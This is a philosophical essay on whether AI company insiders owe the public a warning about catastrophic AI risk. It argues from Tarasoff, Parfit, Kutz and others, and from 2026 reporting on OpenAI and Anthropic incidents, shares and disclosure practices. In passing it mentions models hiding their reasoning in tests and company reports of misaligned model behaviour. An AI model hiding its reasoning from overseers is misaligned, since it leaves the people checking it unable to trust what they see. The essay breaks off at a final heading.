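An American case helps separate what people know about a danger from their relationship to it. The parents of Tatiana Tarasoff gave this account when they sued over her death. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tarasoff. Moore told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior ordered staff not to pursue the matter. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar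 killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists for failing to warn her but could not sue the police. Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, explained that people traditionally have no legal duty to warn others about what a third person might do, unless they have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. Moore, one of the therapists, had such a relationship with his patient, Poddar. The police had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no legal duty to warn her.

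The police also knew about the threat and had no legal duty to warn, but that doesn't prove that knowledge alone isn't enough. They had decided that Poddar was rational, while the therapists still considered him dangerous. Tobriner also left open whether foreseeing the harm could create a duty on its own, because the therapists' relationship with Poddar already settled their case. And a court may have good reasons not to make people pay damages for behaviour that is wrong. Most of us would think badly of a policeman who made a man promise to stay away from a woman but didn't bother to telephone her.

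Some AI researchers have a relationship like Moore's. A safety researcher examines models for signs that they will do harm, as Moore examined Poddar. He doesn't need to have met the potential victims, because Moore's relationship was with the source of the danger. If the comparison holds, the safety researcher's special duty comes from his job, and his knowledge only determines when he has to act on it. The comparison gives no such duty to someone who overhears him in the canteen talking about a failed test.

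### People who depend on us

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin gives knowledge a larger role. He argues that people owe more to their children, friends and patients than to strangers because those groups are particularly vulnerable to what they do. The usual explanation is that people took on these duties by making a promise or choosing a role. For Goodin, the more a person's interests depend on what we do, the greater our responsibility to protect those interests, whether or not we agreed to it.

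On Goodin's account, knowing about a danger matters because it can make other people depend on the person who knows. Suppose a woman walking home at night sees that a bridge has collapsed. If nobody else has seen it, she has a heavy responsibility to flag down the next driver, because his life depends on it. If the police have already closed the road, she has almost no responsibility, even though she knows exactly the same thing.

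The public depends on AI insiders in a similar way, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model or read its logs. AI companies partly create this dependence by choosing to keep some of their results secret, and employees agree to help them, whereas the woman came across the bridge by chance. That seems to give the public a stronger complaint against an employee who stays silent than against someone who learned the same facts by accident, though the employee's agreement may also give her a reason to stay silent.

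Goodin's account can also explain how an insider could owe the warning to the public. If only one employee has seen that a safeguard doesn't work, she is in much the same position as David Miller's drone operator, so the public could have a right to hear from her.

Goodin's account may create too many special duties. A lone passer-by at a pond would have one, and so would the second guest if nobody else had noticed the peanuts. Goodin welcomed results like this because he wanted to show that we have strong duties to strangers for the same reason we have them to our families. But on his account, researchers have a special duty only as long as other people happen to depend on them.

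People can also depend on us without our owing them much. If a man will be heartbroken unless a certain woman marries him, his happiness depends entirely on her, but she doesn't have to marry him. Goodin could reply that she has a very important interest in deciding whom to marry. A researcher's interest in staying silent about a danger is rarely that important, unless speaking would ruin her.

Goodin's account probably creates too many duties, but the bridge case is hard to explain without it.

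Knowledge creates something close to a special duty when the public could act on it but can't get it any other way. OpenAI's security staff had this kind of knowledge in August. The belief that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is different, because thousands of people hold it and many have already said so publicly.

### How much do insiders really know?

Most employees see only a small part of what their company does. Someone who keeps training runs going may never read a safety test, and many people at OpenAI could have learned about the Medicare portal from the news. Marles said that Sam Altman did not mention the break-in when they met earlier in September, according to Bot Mutiny, but this doesn't show that Altman knew about it. Kwon said the people handling it saw it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response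 to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). They may never have considered whether the public should know.

If only actual knowledge counted, though, a company could free everybody from the duty by making sure nobody had all the information. Tobriner's majority avoided this problem by holding therapists responsible for dangers they should have recognised by the standards of their profession. Justice Mosk disagreed with that part. He asked what those standards were, given how bad psychiatrists are at predicting violence, and would have held therapists responsible only for dangers they had predicted.

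Mosk's objection is good against forecasts of extinction, which have no settled standards. It is weaker for incidents, because a manager whose job is to read the reports can't excuse himself by leaving them unread. Goodin thought that when people are vulnerable to a group, its members have to organise themselves to protect those people. So an employee who has part of the relevant information might only have to take it to a colleague who has the rest.

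Insiders may also be wrong about what they see. In *Tarasoff*, the American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists who predict violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that the chance of saving lives justifies the risk of unnecessary warnings. He pointed out that a warning, unlike locking a patient up, doesn't deprive anyone of their liberty.

This reply works less well for AI, since alarming billions of people does more harm than alarming one. AI researchers may also be unusually prone to overrate AI, because people who expect it to transform the world are more likely to take a job building it. And seeing a model hide its reasoning is far from enough to conclude that AI will kill everyone. Insiders have a much bigger advantage over the public in knowing what happened in a test than in predicting what will happen to humanity. They should therefore report what they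 have seen, where they can, and distinguish it from what they fear will happen.

A third reason for doubt is that companies publish some of this information themselves. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. But Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that none of the reports appeared to mention the Medicare portal, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", for security reasons. This may be sensible, since announcing a hole in a server before anyone has fixed it invites others to exploit it. It also means outsiders can wait longest to learn about the cases that affect them most.

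Reporting can get faster. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, as KBC reports. If companies promptly published everything outsiders needed to know, their employees would have little left to reveal, and this ground would require little of them. An employee who wants to meet her duty without much personal sacrifice could start by pressing her company to publish this information promptly.

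### What the four people know

The chief executive can ask to see any test result or incident report, and he decides which of them stay secret. The public depends on him more than on anyone else in the company, and he can reduce that dependence by publishing more. He also has less excuse for not knowing things, because people will tell him if he asks.

The safety researcher probably knows more about the failures than his chief executive does, and he may be one of the few people who understand them. He should press the developer to publish them. If it refuses, he should at least say publicly that he thinks the safeguards are inadequate, although his confidentiality agreement might stop him from revealing the results.

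The safety researcher might feel he has done enough by recommending a delay. Moore had tried to have Poddar confined, but his superior overruled him. Tobriner thought a duty to win an argument with one's superior would be "rather onerous", and the court did not hold Moore liable for losing it. But it still allowed Tarasoff's parents to sue him for failing to warn her. Similarly, the researcher isn't to blame if the developer rejects his advice, but he may still have to warn the people the delay would have protected.

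The engineer knows what the next model can do and how worried her colleagues are. Hundreds of other employees know this too, so the public depends on them as a group more than on her. She should do her share by saying honestly what people in her position believe. She can do this without revealing secrets. If she discovers an incident that only a few people know about, she has a much stronger duty to make sure somebody tells the people affected.

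The professor knows only what is public. She may understand it better than most people and can explain it to them, but so can thousands of other experts. If the safety researcher privately told her about a failed test, the public might then depend on her, too, to disclose it. Unless that happens, this ground requires no more of her than of the film star.

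## Does helping to build the risk create a duty to warn of it?

A woman drops a glass bottle on a cycle path at dusk. Anyone who sees the broken glass ought to warn the next cyclist if that is easy, but she has to sweep it up or, if she can't, stay and wave people round it, even if she misses her train. If a stranger had dropped the bottle, she could probably warn one cyclist and then catch the train. She has to stay because people who create a danger must guard others against it.

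This is a rectificatory duty, a duty to put right, or guard others against, what one has wrongly or dangerously brought about. The woman owes this special duty to the people in danger. A cyclist who rides into the glass has a complaint against her that he doesn't have against a passer-by who kept quiet. So if AI researchers are endangering the public, they owe the public a warning that the film star doesn't owe, however many followers she has.

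### Fires and phones

English criminal law punishes people for failing to act only if they had a duty to act. *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission* lists creating a dangerous situation as one source of such a duty, along with close family ties and voluntarily taking responsibility for someone.

In *Regina v Miller*, the defendant fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress on fire, then moved to the next room and went back to sleep. Since he had started the fire by accident, the House of Lords had to decide whether an unintentional act and a later intentional omission could together amount to arson (ICLR, *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant*, 1983). It held that they could. Lord Diplock saw no reason to exempt people who do nothing about "a danger that one has oneself created" when they have the power to act.

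The smoker told the police that he left the fire because he had nothing to put it out with. This was a poor excuse, because he could have called the fire brigade. Similarly, an engineer who can't stop her company's training runs by herself can still tell people about the danger.

American courts have a similar principle, called the continuing-risk rule, for deciding who must pay for injuries. People whose conduct creates a continuing risk must warn, protect or rescue the people it threatens. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, applies this even to people who did nothing legally wrong in creating the risk. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, 32 American jurisdictions have adopted the rule, but few cases apply it. Arizona's Supreme Court, for example, held that an employer had no duty to protect the public from asbestos fibres that its workers may have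 carried home on their clothes. Judges seem to like the principle but worry about where it would lead.

Courts more readily require manufacturers to warn customers about the risks of using their products. In 2016 Samsung received many reports that its new Galaxy Note 7 phones were catching fire. It told customers to switch them off and recalled them, at a cost of about $5.3 billion. Samsung later traced the fires to errors by the phones' two battery suppliers, but it still had to warn customers because it had sold the phones.

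These cases support a duty for AI companies more directly than for their staff. A customer whose Samsung phone burnt his hand would sue the company, and it would be odd to sue an engineer who had worked on the casing. If an engineer has her own duty to warn the public, it has to come from her part in what the company does.

### Before anyone is hurt

Even the people warning that AI may one day kill everyone don't think today's models could. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times, reports that Coxon told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now. It may seem strange to have a duty to put something right before it has gone wrong.

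But the woman's duty began when her bottle broke, before any cyclist came along. Something had already gone wrong, because the path was more dangerous than before and the people using it didn't know. If she had waited until somebody fell, a warning would have been too late for him, though she could still have apologised and paid for his bicycle. After an extinction there would be nobody left to apologise to or compensate, so if AI researchers owe the public anything for endangering it, they have to provide it beforehand.

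A better version of this objection is that the glass is already on the path, whereas the models that could kill everyone don't exist yet. But the people who plan an explosion at a quarry have to sound a siren before they set it off. Similarly, people who are working towards a dangerous system can owe others a warning before they finish it. They do need good reason to think that their work is leading there, which a student who trains a small model for a class doesn't have.

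### Three thousand people and one risk

The woman dropped the bottle on her own, but thousands of people help to build a frontier model, and hardly any of them is decisive. Suppose that the 3,000 staff of an AI company jointly create a 5% risk of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths. How many of those deaths should we attribute to the engineer?

One answer is to divide the total equally. 400 million divided by 3,000 is about 133,000 expected deaths each.

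The engineer might reply that this figure is far too high, because she is replaceable. If she had never taken the job, somebody else would have done it with much the same result. Suppose this removes 99% of her effect on the risk, perhaps leaving 1% because her replacement would have been very slightly slower. Then about 1,300 of the 133,000 expected deaths remain.

The figures are all invented, and both answers shrink if 5% is too high. The first would still be about 100 times the second, because they measure different things. We get 133,000 by dividing up what the staff have done together, without asking what would have happened otherwise. We get 1,300 by comparing the world with the engineer in it to a world without her.

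Unlike equal shares, the differences that individuals make don't have to add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate with three judges, two of whom vote for the same speaker. Either of those two could have made her lose by voting the other way, so each made all the difference to her victory, as did the speaker herself. Counted this way, their contributions add up to three victories, although there was only one.

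In the AI example, if each of the 3,000 people makes a difference of about 1,300 deaths, their differences add up to only 4 million, and nobody seems to cause the other 396 million. But if all 3,000 had stayed away, the company could hardly have replaced them all, and the risk from its models would have fallen by much more than 1%. So replaceability can make each person's effect look small even when the group's effect is enormous.

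Dividing responsibility equally is also a problem, because it makes a recruit who joined last week responsible for as many deaths as the chief executive who decided to build the models. We could instead give people shares based on what they did, but there is no agreed way to compare a year of fixing crashed training runs with signing a budget.

### Parfit on what people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed both ways of counting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and thought counting by equal shares was a mistake. In one of his examples, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to lift them out. If four people are already on their way and a fifth joins them, his equal share of the rescue is 20 lives, but he hasn't saved anyone, because the other four would have rescued the miners without him. If he could save ten other people elsewhere,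 he should go there instead.

Parfit also thought that people can act wrongly without making a difference. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody. On this view, the engineer can't excuse herself by proving she is replaceable, even if her replacement would have been just as good.

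This raises the problem of who belongs to the set. If the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but that doesn't make Astaire a murderer. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This excludes Astaire, and probably the cooks in the AI company's canteen. The test is harder to apply to the engineers. If any 500 of them could have halted the work by leaving, a huge number of groups tie for smallest, and the test gives no way to choose which one to blame. Parfit noticed the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four.

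A few years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote of his earlier view that "the mistake was mine". He argued that we never need to look at what people do together, because the effects of single acts are enough. If the two gunmen shot at the same time by coincidence, each had reason to think that his own bullet would kill. If they had agreed to shoot, each had made it more likely that the other would. Parfit also imagined a city like Los Angeles in which many drivers fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. No driver noticeably affects anyone's health, but each has a tiny effect on a great many people, and these effects add up.

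On this later view, 1,300 is the better of the two figures for the engineer's contribution, and it is still dreadful. But someone whose replacement would have had exactly the same effect might bear no responsibility, unless her staying encourages her colleagues to stay too.

Eggleston (2009), in *Does Participation Matter?*, accuses Parfit of inconsistency about whether it matters that someone takes part in a harmful project without making a difference to it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had in mind the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the toxic leak at Bhopal. She agrees with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore acts that do imperceptible harm to many people, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable.

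Parfit's treatment of small chances is more convincing. Because someone else would do her job if she didn't, the engineer raises the chance of extinction by only about one in 6 million, and she might think that too small to matter. Parfit answers, much as Kosonen does about the asteroid, that if nuclear engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophe from each component, there would soon be a catastrophe, because there are many components in many reactors. An AI company with thousands of employees has the same problem if each of them ignores the small risk they add.

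### Kutz on taking part

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, thinks that a person's accountability for a collective harm does not depend on how many others took part. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen. The city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. But Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds that each airman is accountable for the firestorm because he intentionally took part in the raid, even if the air force could have replaced him. This is a theory of complicity, which means responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out.

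Kutz thinks that what participants must answer for depends on their position and their relation to the victims, and he also discusses people who refuse to see what their work contributes to. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, stresses that complicity is an additional responsibility, so a person who directly causes a harm is accountable for that as well.

Some philosophers think Kutz was too quick to reject causation as a basis for responsibility. In their view, an airman who bombed Dresden helped to burn it, even though it would have burned without him. If they are right, we can hold him responsible for what he helped to cause, whether or not he was replaceable.

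Kutz's theory suits AI companies quite well. Their staff know they are working on a shared project, and most intend to do their part. A power station that supplies a data centre also contributes to the training, but its workers don't usually think of themselves as building an AI model. The theory therefore picks out the people who matter better than Parfit's smallest group does.

Kutz's argument doesn't fully establish a duty to warn. He was writing about wrongs that groups commit and harms that they cause, while many people at AI companies deny that they are doing anything wrong. And being accountable might only mean having to explain oneself or apologise. The philosopher Michael Davis has based a theory of whistleblowing on complicity, but the broken bottle example offers a simpler argument for the duty. If one person who creates a danger must guard others against it, so must people who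 create one together.

### Does it matter that someone else would have done it?

Gardner, a legal philosopher, asks what to do about wrongs that other people will commit whatever one does. This question matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to take a job at an AI company, because turning it down will achieve very little if she is replaceable, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to warn people about work she has already done.

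Suppose that if the host hadn't made the peanut sauce, his brother would have made it from the same recipe. The guest would have been in just as much danger, but the host still has to say what is in the sauce because he made it. He can't shift that duty to his brother, who didn't make it.

Suppose ten cooks each add a pinch of ground peanut to a guest's meal, too little to hurt anybody on its own. Any cook who knows about the guest's allergy and what the others added ought to speak up. Each owes the guest a full warning, so if nine of them leave without speaking, the tenth has to give it alone. David Miller thought that in a rescue, by contrast, each person owes the victims only a fair share of the work.

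So the engineer has a duty to warn whether we use 133,000 or 1,300. The size of her contribution matters more for how much she has to give up to warn people. But even the smaller figure is about 16 times the 80 expected lives that her blog post might save, so it is hardly a reason to ask little of her.

### People who make things safer

A safety researcher could object that he is reducing the risk. If he finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it, his work lowers the expected number of deaths, and it would be perverse to say that he owes the public a warning because he helped to endanger it.

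This is a good reply if it is true, but he can't easily know whether it is. His tests might lead the company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. If he makes models more reliable, he probably also makes them easier to sell, which pays for bigger ones. On Parfit's later view, what matters is whether these effects outweigh the good he does. Kutz might judge him more harshly. A navigator who joined the Dresden raid to steer the bombs away from hospitals would have had a better motive than the rest of his crew, but he would still have taken part in the raid.

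Companies make a similar argument. Huamani notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety there and thought their own approach was more responsible. If less careful companies will build superintelligence anyway, it might be better for a careful one to get there first. There is some evidence that Anthropic is careful. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, even Coxon said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, although he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He also thought people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

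Suppose the argument is right, and the total risk of extinction would be 12% without the careful company but is 10% with it. Then the company is saving 160 million expected lives. But half of the remaining 10% might come from its own models, in which case it is also exposing everyone to a 5% chance of death. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire from spreading. They may be right to do this, and it may save a town, but they still have to warn anyone camping on the strip.

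An argument that the work lowers the total risk, if it succeeds, justifies doing the work but not keeping quiet about the risk, unless the warning itself would force a careful company to stop and leave the work to worse ones. This is possible, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the New York Times in February that he thought "something will go wrong with someone's AI system", and Anthropic has kept growing.

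### People who could not have known

When the professor published her training method, she had no reason to think anyone would use it to build something dangerous. It seems unfair to treat her like the engineer, who knows what she is working on.

Parfit imagined someone claiming that Hitler's parents acted wrongly by having a child. Having him would have been wrong if they had known what he would do, but they couldn't have known, so nobody should blame them. Lawyers make a related distinction between causing harm and creating a risk of it. Stapleton (2009) criticises the drafters of the Restatement for suggesting that anyone whose conduct was a factual cause of harm must also have created a risk of that harm. The professor's paper may be a factual cause of a future catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without it, even if publishing the paper wasn't risky.

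But the smoker was asleep when he dropped his cigarette, so he didn't know what he was doing either. His duty began when he woke up and saw the flames. The professor is in a similar position, since she now believes that AI has at least a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and knows that the developer uses her method. She can have a duty to warn people about what her method has led to, even though she isn't to blame for publishing it.

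Another reason her duty is weaker than the smoker's is that a fire spreads by itself, whereas her method became dangerous only because of how other people chose to use it. They had plenty of chances to stop, and they bear more responsibility than she does. If she were still improving the method for them, she would be in much the same position as the engineer.

Innocence also affects how much a person has to give up. Suppose one driver skids on ice that nobody could have seen and blocks a mountain road, while another blocks the road because he was texting. Both ought to warn oncoming traffic. But if they can only do this by walking half a mile in freezing rain, the driver who was texting has much less right to complain, because he could have avoided the walk by driving properly. In the same way, people who contribute to a risk innocently still have a duty to warn of it, but a weaker one than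 people who contribute knowingly, because it requires them to give up less.

### Shouldn't they just stop?

Someone could object that if AI researchers think their work might kill everyone, they should stop doing it, and that a warning looks like a way of feeling better about continuing. A man throwing bricks off a roof should stop, not just shout "Look out below". Coxon seems to have taken this objection seriously, because he first decided only to leave. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, according to International Business Times.

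The objection is right that giving a warning doesn't make it acceptable to continue the work. But stopping isn't enough either, just as it wasn't for the builder with the loose scaffold. After an engineer resigns, the company goes on using the systems she helped to build.

The more replaceable a researcher is, the less she reduces the risk by resigning. If somebody else will do 99% of what she did, her resignation removes only 1% of her effect on the risk. Her replacement probably won't warn anybody on her behalf, so her warning may well be worth more than her resignation.

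Researchers who ought to stop but don't should still warn the public, just as a man who drives through a village at 90 miles an hour should at least sound his horn. Some researchers may be right to carry on, if their work really does lower the total risk, but they owe the public a warning too, as the firefighters do.

### What the four people helped to build

The engineer is the clearest case. She knows what she is contributing to and does so every day, and the largest training runs would stop without people like her. The only thing the duty of easy rescue clearly required of her was to sign a joint letter, perhaps with a sentence or two of her own. Because she contributes to the risk, she should say publicly and under her own name that she believes her work could kill everyone, and roughly how likely she thinks this is.

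A researcher who helped create a risk may have to warn of it even if she loses a lot by doing so. A man who walks past a drowning child must muddy his clothes to help, but most of us wouldn't insist that he miss a once-in-a-lifetime job interview if plenty of other people were about to jump in. If he had knocked the child into the pond himself, we would expect him to miss the interview and to jump in even at some risk of injury. Someone has to bear the burden of a danger, and it is fairer to place it on the person who knowingly created the danger than on people who had no say.

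If the engineer ought to stop the work, she would have to give up her job even if she said nothing, so the risk of losing it hardly excuses her from warning the public. If she is right to carry on, perhaps because her company is making things safer, that risk is a better excuse. Even then, this ground can require her to risk a serious career setback, which a duty of rescue probably could not. But it is hard to believe that it requires her to ruin herself, since she is one of 3,000 people and her warning alone will probably change nothing.

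The safety researcher's duty depends on the effect of his work. If it makes a catastrophe less likely overall, he has little or no duty to warn the public as a contributor to the risk, although what he knows may still give him one. If he suspects that his tests mainly help the developer release models faster, he is a contributor like the engineer and has the same duty to warn.

The professor owes a warning, but only one that takes fairly little sacrifice. She should write the article that the duty of easy rescue already required of her, and it would be natural for her to mention that the developer uses her method. She can no longer leave the warning to other experts who understand the danger equally well, because they didn't help to create it. She doesn't have to give up her career over a danger she couldn't have foreseen.

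The chief executive has contributed more to the risk than anyone else at the developer. Whether his authority over its decisions gives him further duties is a separate question. Without his approval, there would be no training runs for the engineer to look after. He can't plausibly say that he is just one of 3,000, or that somebody else would have built the same company. He should warn the public himself, plainly and repeatedly, even if he upsets his investors or loses his position.

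## Does profiting from AI development add a duty?

Profiting from the danger of AI is easy to confuse with helping to create it, because most people who build frontier models do both. A nurse who inherits shares in an AI company gains a good deal if it does well, though she has never worked on AI or given the company any money. If the engineer looked after the training runs as an unpaid volunteer, she would gain nothing, but she would still be adding to the danger and would owe the public the same warning as if she were paid.

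Profit could matter in three ways. It could be a ground of its own, so that anyone who profits from AI development owes the public a warning for that reason alone. It could create a conflict of interest that people have to declare when they speak. Or it could make speaking out easier, since a rich person can better afford to lose her job.

### The wrong driveway

In a 1975 example from the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, a woman pays a company to pave her driveway, but an enemy of hers swaps the instructions. While everyone is out, the workers pave her neighbour's driveway instead. The neighbour had no part in the trick, but he has a new driveway at her expense. Fullinwider thought that the neighbour owed her nothing because he hadn't chosen the benefit.

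Daniel Butt, a political theorist, defends the opposite view in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007). He argues that someone who sincerely thinks an act was unjust should want to undo its effects, so it is inconsistent to condemn the act and then refuse to help the victim because one has benefited from it. If the enemy has vanished, the neighbour should pay the woman something. But Butt doesn't think innocent beneficiaries should have to pay so much that they end up worse off than if the injustice had never happened. If a driveway that cost £5,000 is worth only £500 to the neighbour, he owes her £500 at most.

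Robert Goodin and Christian Barry also think that beneficiaries can owe something. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), they ask what a person owes merely for having gained from a wrong he took no part in. If he can simply hand the benefit back to its rightful owner, they think he should.

Carl Knight, in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013), objects that examples like these could equally show that lucky people in general should help unlucky ones. Suppose a second neighbour won an identical driveway in a raffle. He is just as lucky and innocent as the first, so it seems arbitrary to make only the first compensate the woman. The best reply is that only the first neighbour has something she paid for.

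This reply is harder to apply to AI, because nobody took the engineer's shares from the public. But the public does bear a risk that AI companies don't pay to insure. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, it wrote that perhaps even the whole insurance industry could not cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If the company had to pay for that insurance, its shares would be worth much less. Its shareholders therefore gain partly because everyone else carries the uninsured risk without being paid for it.

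Even so, the beneficiary argument supports a duty to compensate rather than a duty to warn. The neighbour owes the woman money because money would make up for her loss. His new driveway gives him no reason to warn the street about her enemy. If the nurse owes something for her shares, she could likewise settle the debt by giving her gains to people trying to make AI safer. Coxon's promise to give away the value of his OpenAI stake is close to what Butt's argument would require, and he could have kept that promise without posting anything.

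### Gains before any harm

Butt was mainly concerned with past injustices, whose victims had already lost something. Suppose instead that a man inherits a field with a fireworks factory on it, next to some family homes, and continues to collect the rent. If the factory explodes, he should probably give some of the rent to the injured. Until then there is no loss for him to compensate, unless exposing the families to the risk has already wronged them. That depends partly on how likely an explosion is and what the families get in return. So anyone making the beneficiary argument must first show that building AI wrongs the public, which many people at AI companies deny.

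If AI goes well, the argument also covers too many people. A patient who recovers thanks to an AI-designed drug has benefited from the same work that endangered him. If every beneficiary had a duty to warn, most of the world would soon have one, and it would again be a general duty. Limiting it to people who gain far more than they risk would still include the nurse.

### A fair exchange of risks

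The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a more promising account of how gains and risks relate. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the idea that each of us has a pro tanto right that others do not expose us to danger. Taken alone, this would rule out driving, because every driver puts others at some risk. But the others may drive too, and nearly everyone is better off with cars. Hansson concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This leaves open whether she must also consent.

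Hansson's proposal is stricter than weighing total harms against total benefits. Under it, a factory that poisons one village's well can't justify the harm by making a thousand customers elsewhere slightly richer, because the villagers don't benefit.

Suppose again that one company exposes everybody to a 5% risk of death. If a life is worth $10 million, this risk costs each person $500,000. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, which is less than $190 for each of the world's 8 billion people. So even if such a company gave all its shares to humanity, people would come out ahead only if AI itself brought them far larger benefits.

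People exposed to AI's risks might also benefit from it. After Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and about how AI could speed up medical progress (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A man with an incurable disease today could reasonably think a 5% risk worth taking, but a healthy teenager might not. On Hansson's account, the man's gain doesn't make up for her risk.

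The risk is also much less mutual than in driving. Drivers endanger each other about equally, whereas the teenager does nothing that exposes AI researchers to a 5% risk of death. The researchers would die in the catastrophe too, but they are very well paid for their work.

A defender of AI companies could reply that Hansson doesn't say exactly how much one system includes. People have put up with risks from new technology for centuries, from steam engines to X-rays, and most of us are better off as a result. This is a decent reply for ordinary accidents, since people who lose from one technology often gain from the next, but it fails for extinction because there would be no next technology to gain from.

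On Hansson's account, AI companies may well be treating the public unfairly. The obvious remedies are to lower the risk or share the gains, and a warning does neither. It can only help people see that they have a bad deal and demand a better one. The unfairness also doesn't depend on profit, since a charity that built the same models and gave away every penny would expose the teenager to the same risk. The duty falls on whoever imposes the risk, so the nurse doesn't have it.

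### What the staff own

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's staff at about $232 billion, an average of $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its plans for a share offering. It filed publicly on 26 October and raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share before trading began on 19 November.

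Many Anthropic employees hold much less equity than the average. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million (Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*). The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million before tax, counting only vested equity, which staff have already earned the right to keep. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* notes that the prospectus doesn't show how the wealth is divided and that Reuters could not verify either estimate.

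OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public in June, but Sam Altman later called this an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the listing has been delayed (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Its staff have been able to sell shares anyway. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion worth, an average of about $11 million each, and around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million (Mint, *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*). In August 2026, the company bought $7 billion of shares from staff, according to Rahmoune (2026) in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*.

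Some of this money will go to charity. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which Fore puts at about $19.9 billion each. Staff who joined before May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company will add three shares for every one they pledge. Gifts like these could meet a duty to give up tainted gains, and they may make the exchange with the public somewhat fairer. But a founder who gave away everything would still have to tell people about a danger he had helped create.

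### Declaring an interest

A doctor who recommends a drug should tell her patient if she owns shares in the company that makes it. Her advice may still be right, but the shares might have influenced it without her noticing, and the patient can allow for this only if he knows about them.

AI researchers have the same duty. If the engineer tells the public that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, she should mention that she owns shares in a company that builds it. A colleague who says there is nothing to worry about should mention his shares too. His are probably more relevant, since reassurance is more obviously good for business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, multiple employees of AI companies fear that their executives will put profit before safety when they decide what to release. This fear about the future doesn't prove that any executive has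 done so, but it is a good reason to ask what people own.

Declaring an interest takes one sentence, and leaving it out is hard to excuse. But this duty applies only to people who speak, so it gives the engineer no reason to speak up.

### Being able to afford it

Wealth matters more to how much we can ask of people. The duty of easy rescue didn't clearly require the engineer to warn the public alone if she would lose her job for it. But Anthropic let staff other than its founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, which for an average holding is about $4.4 million before tax. Losing a job is a much smaller sacrifice for somebody with that much money. It would be just as small if she had won the money in a lottery, so her profit doesn't create a duty here, though the money does remove losing her job as an excuse for not warning the public.

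Shares that she hasn't received yet have the opposite effect. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, but only about $73 billion had vested, so people could lose the other $46 billion by leaving. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said very few employees had left and that they understood what they might be giving up (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*). Speaking out can put equity at risk too, as it did for Daniel Kokotajlo when he left OpenAI in 2024.

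Still, it would be odd to let the engineer count all of this as a cost. A landlord who hides a gas leak from his tenants can't use the lost rent as an excuse, because he earns that rent by putting them in the dangerous house. If the engineer's shares are valuable because she and her colleagues are exposing the public to a serious risk, the fear of losing them is a poor excuse for not mentioning the risk. Profit therefore makes her duty as a contributor more demanding, though it would not create a duty by itself.

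### What investors were told

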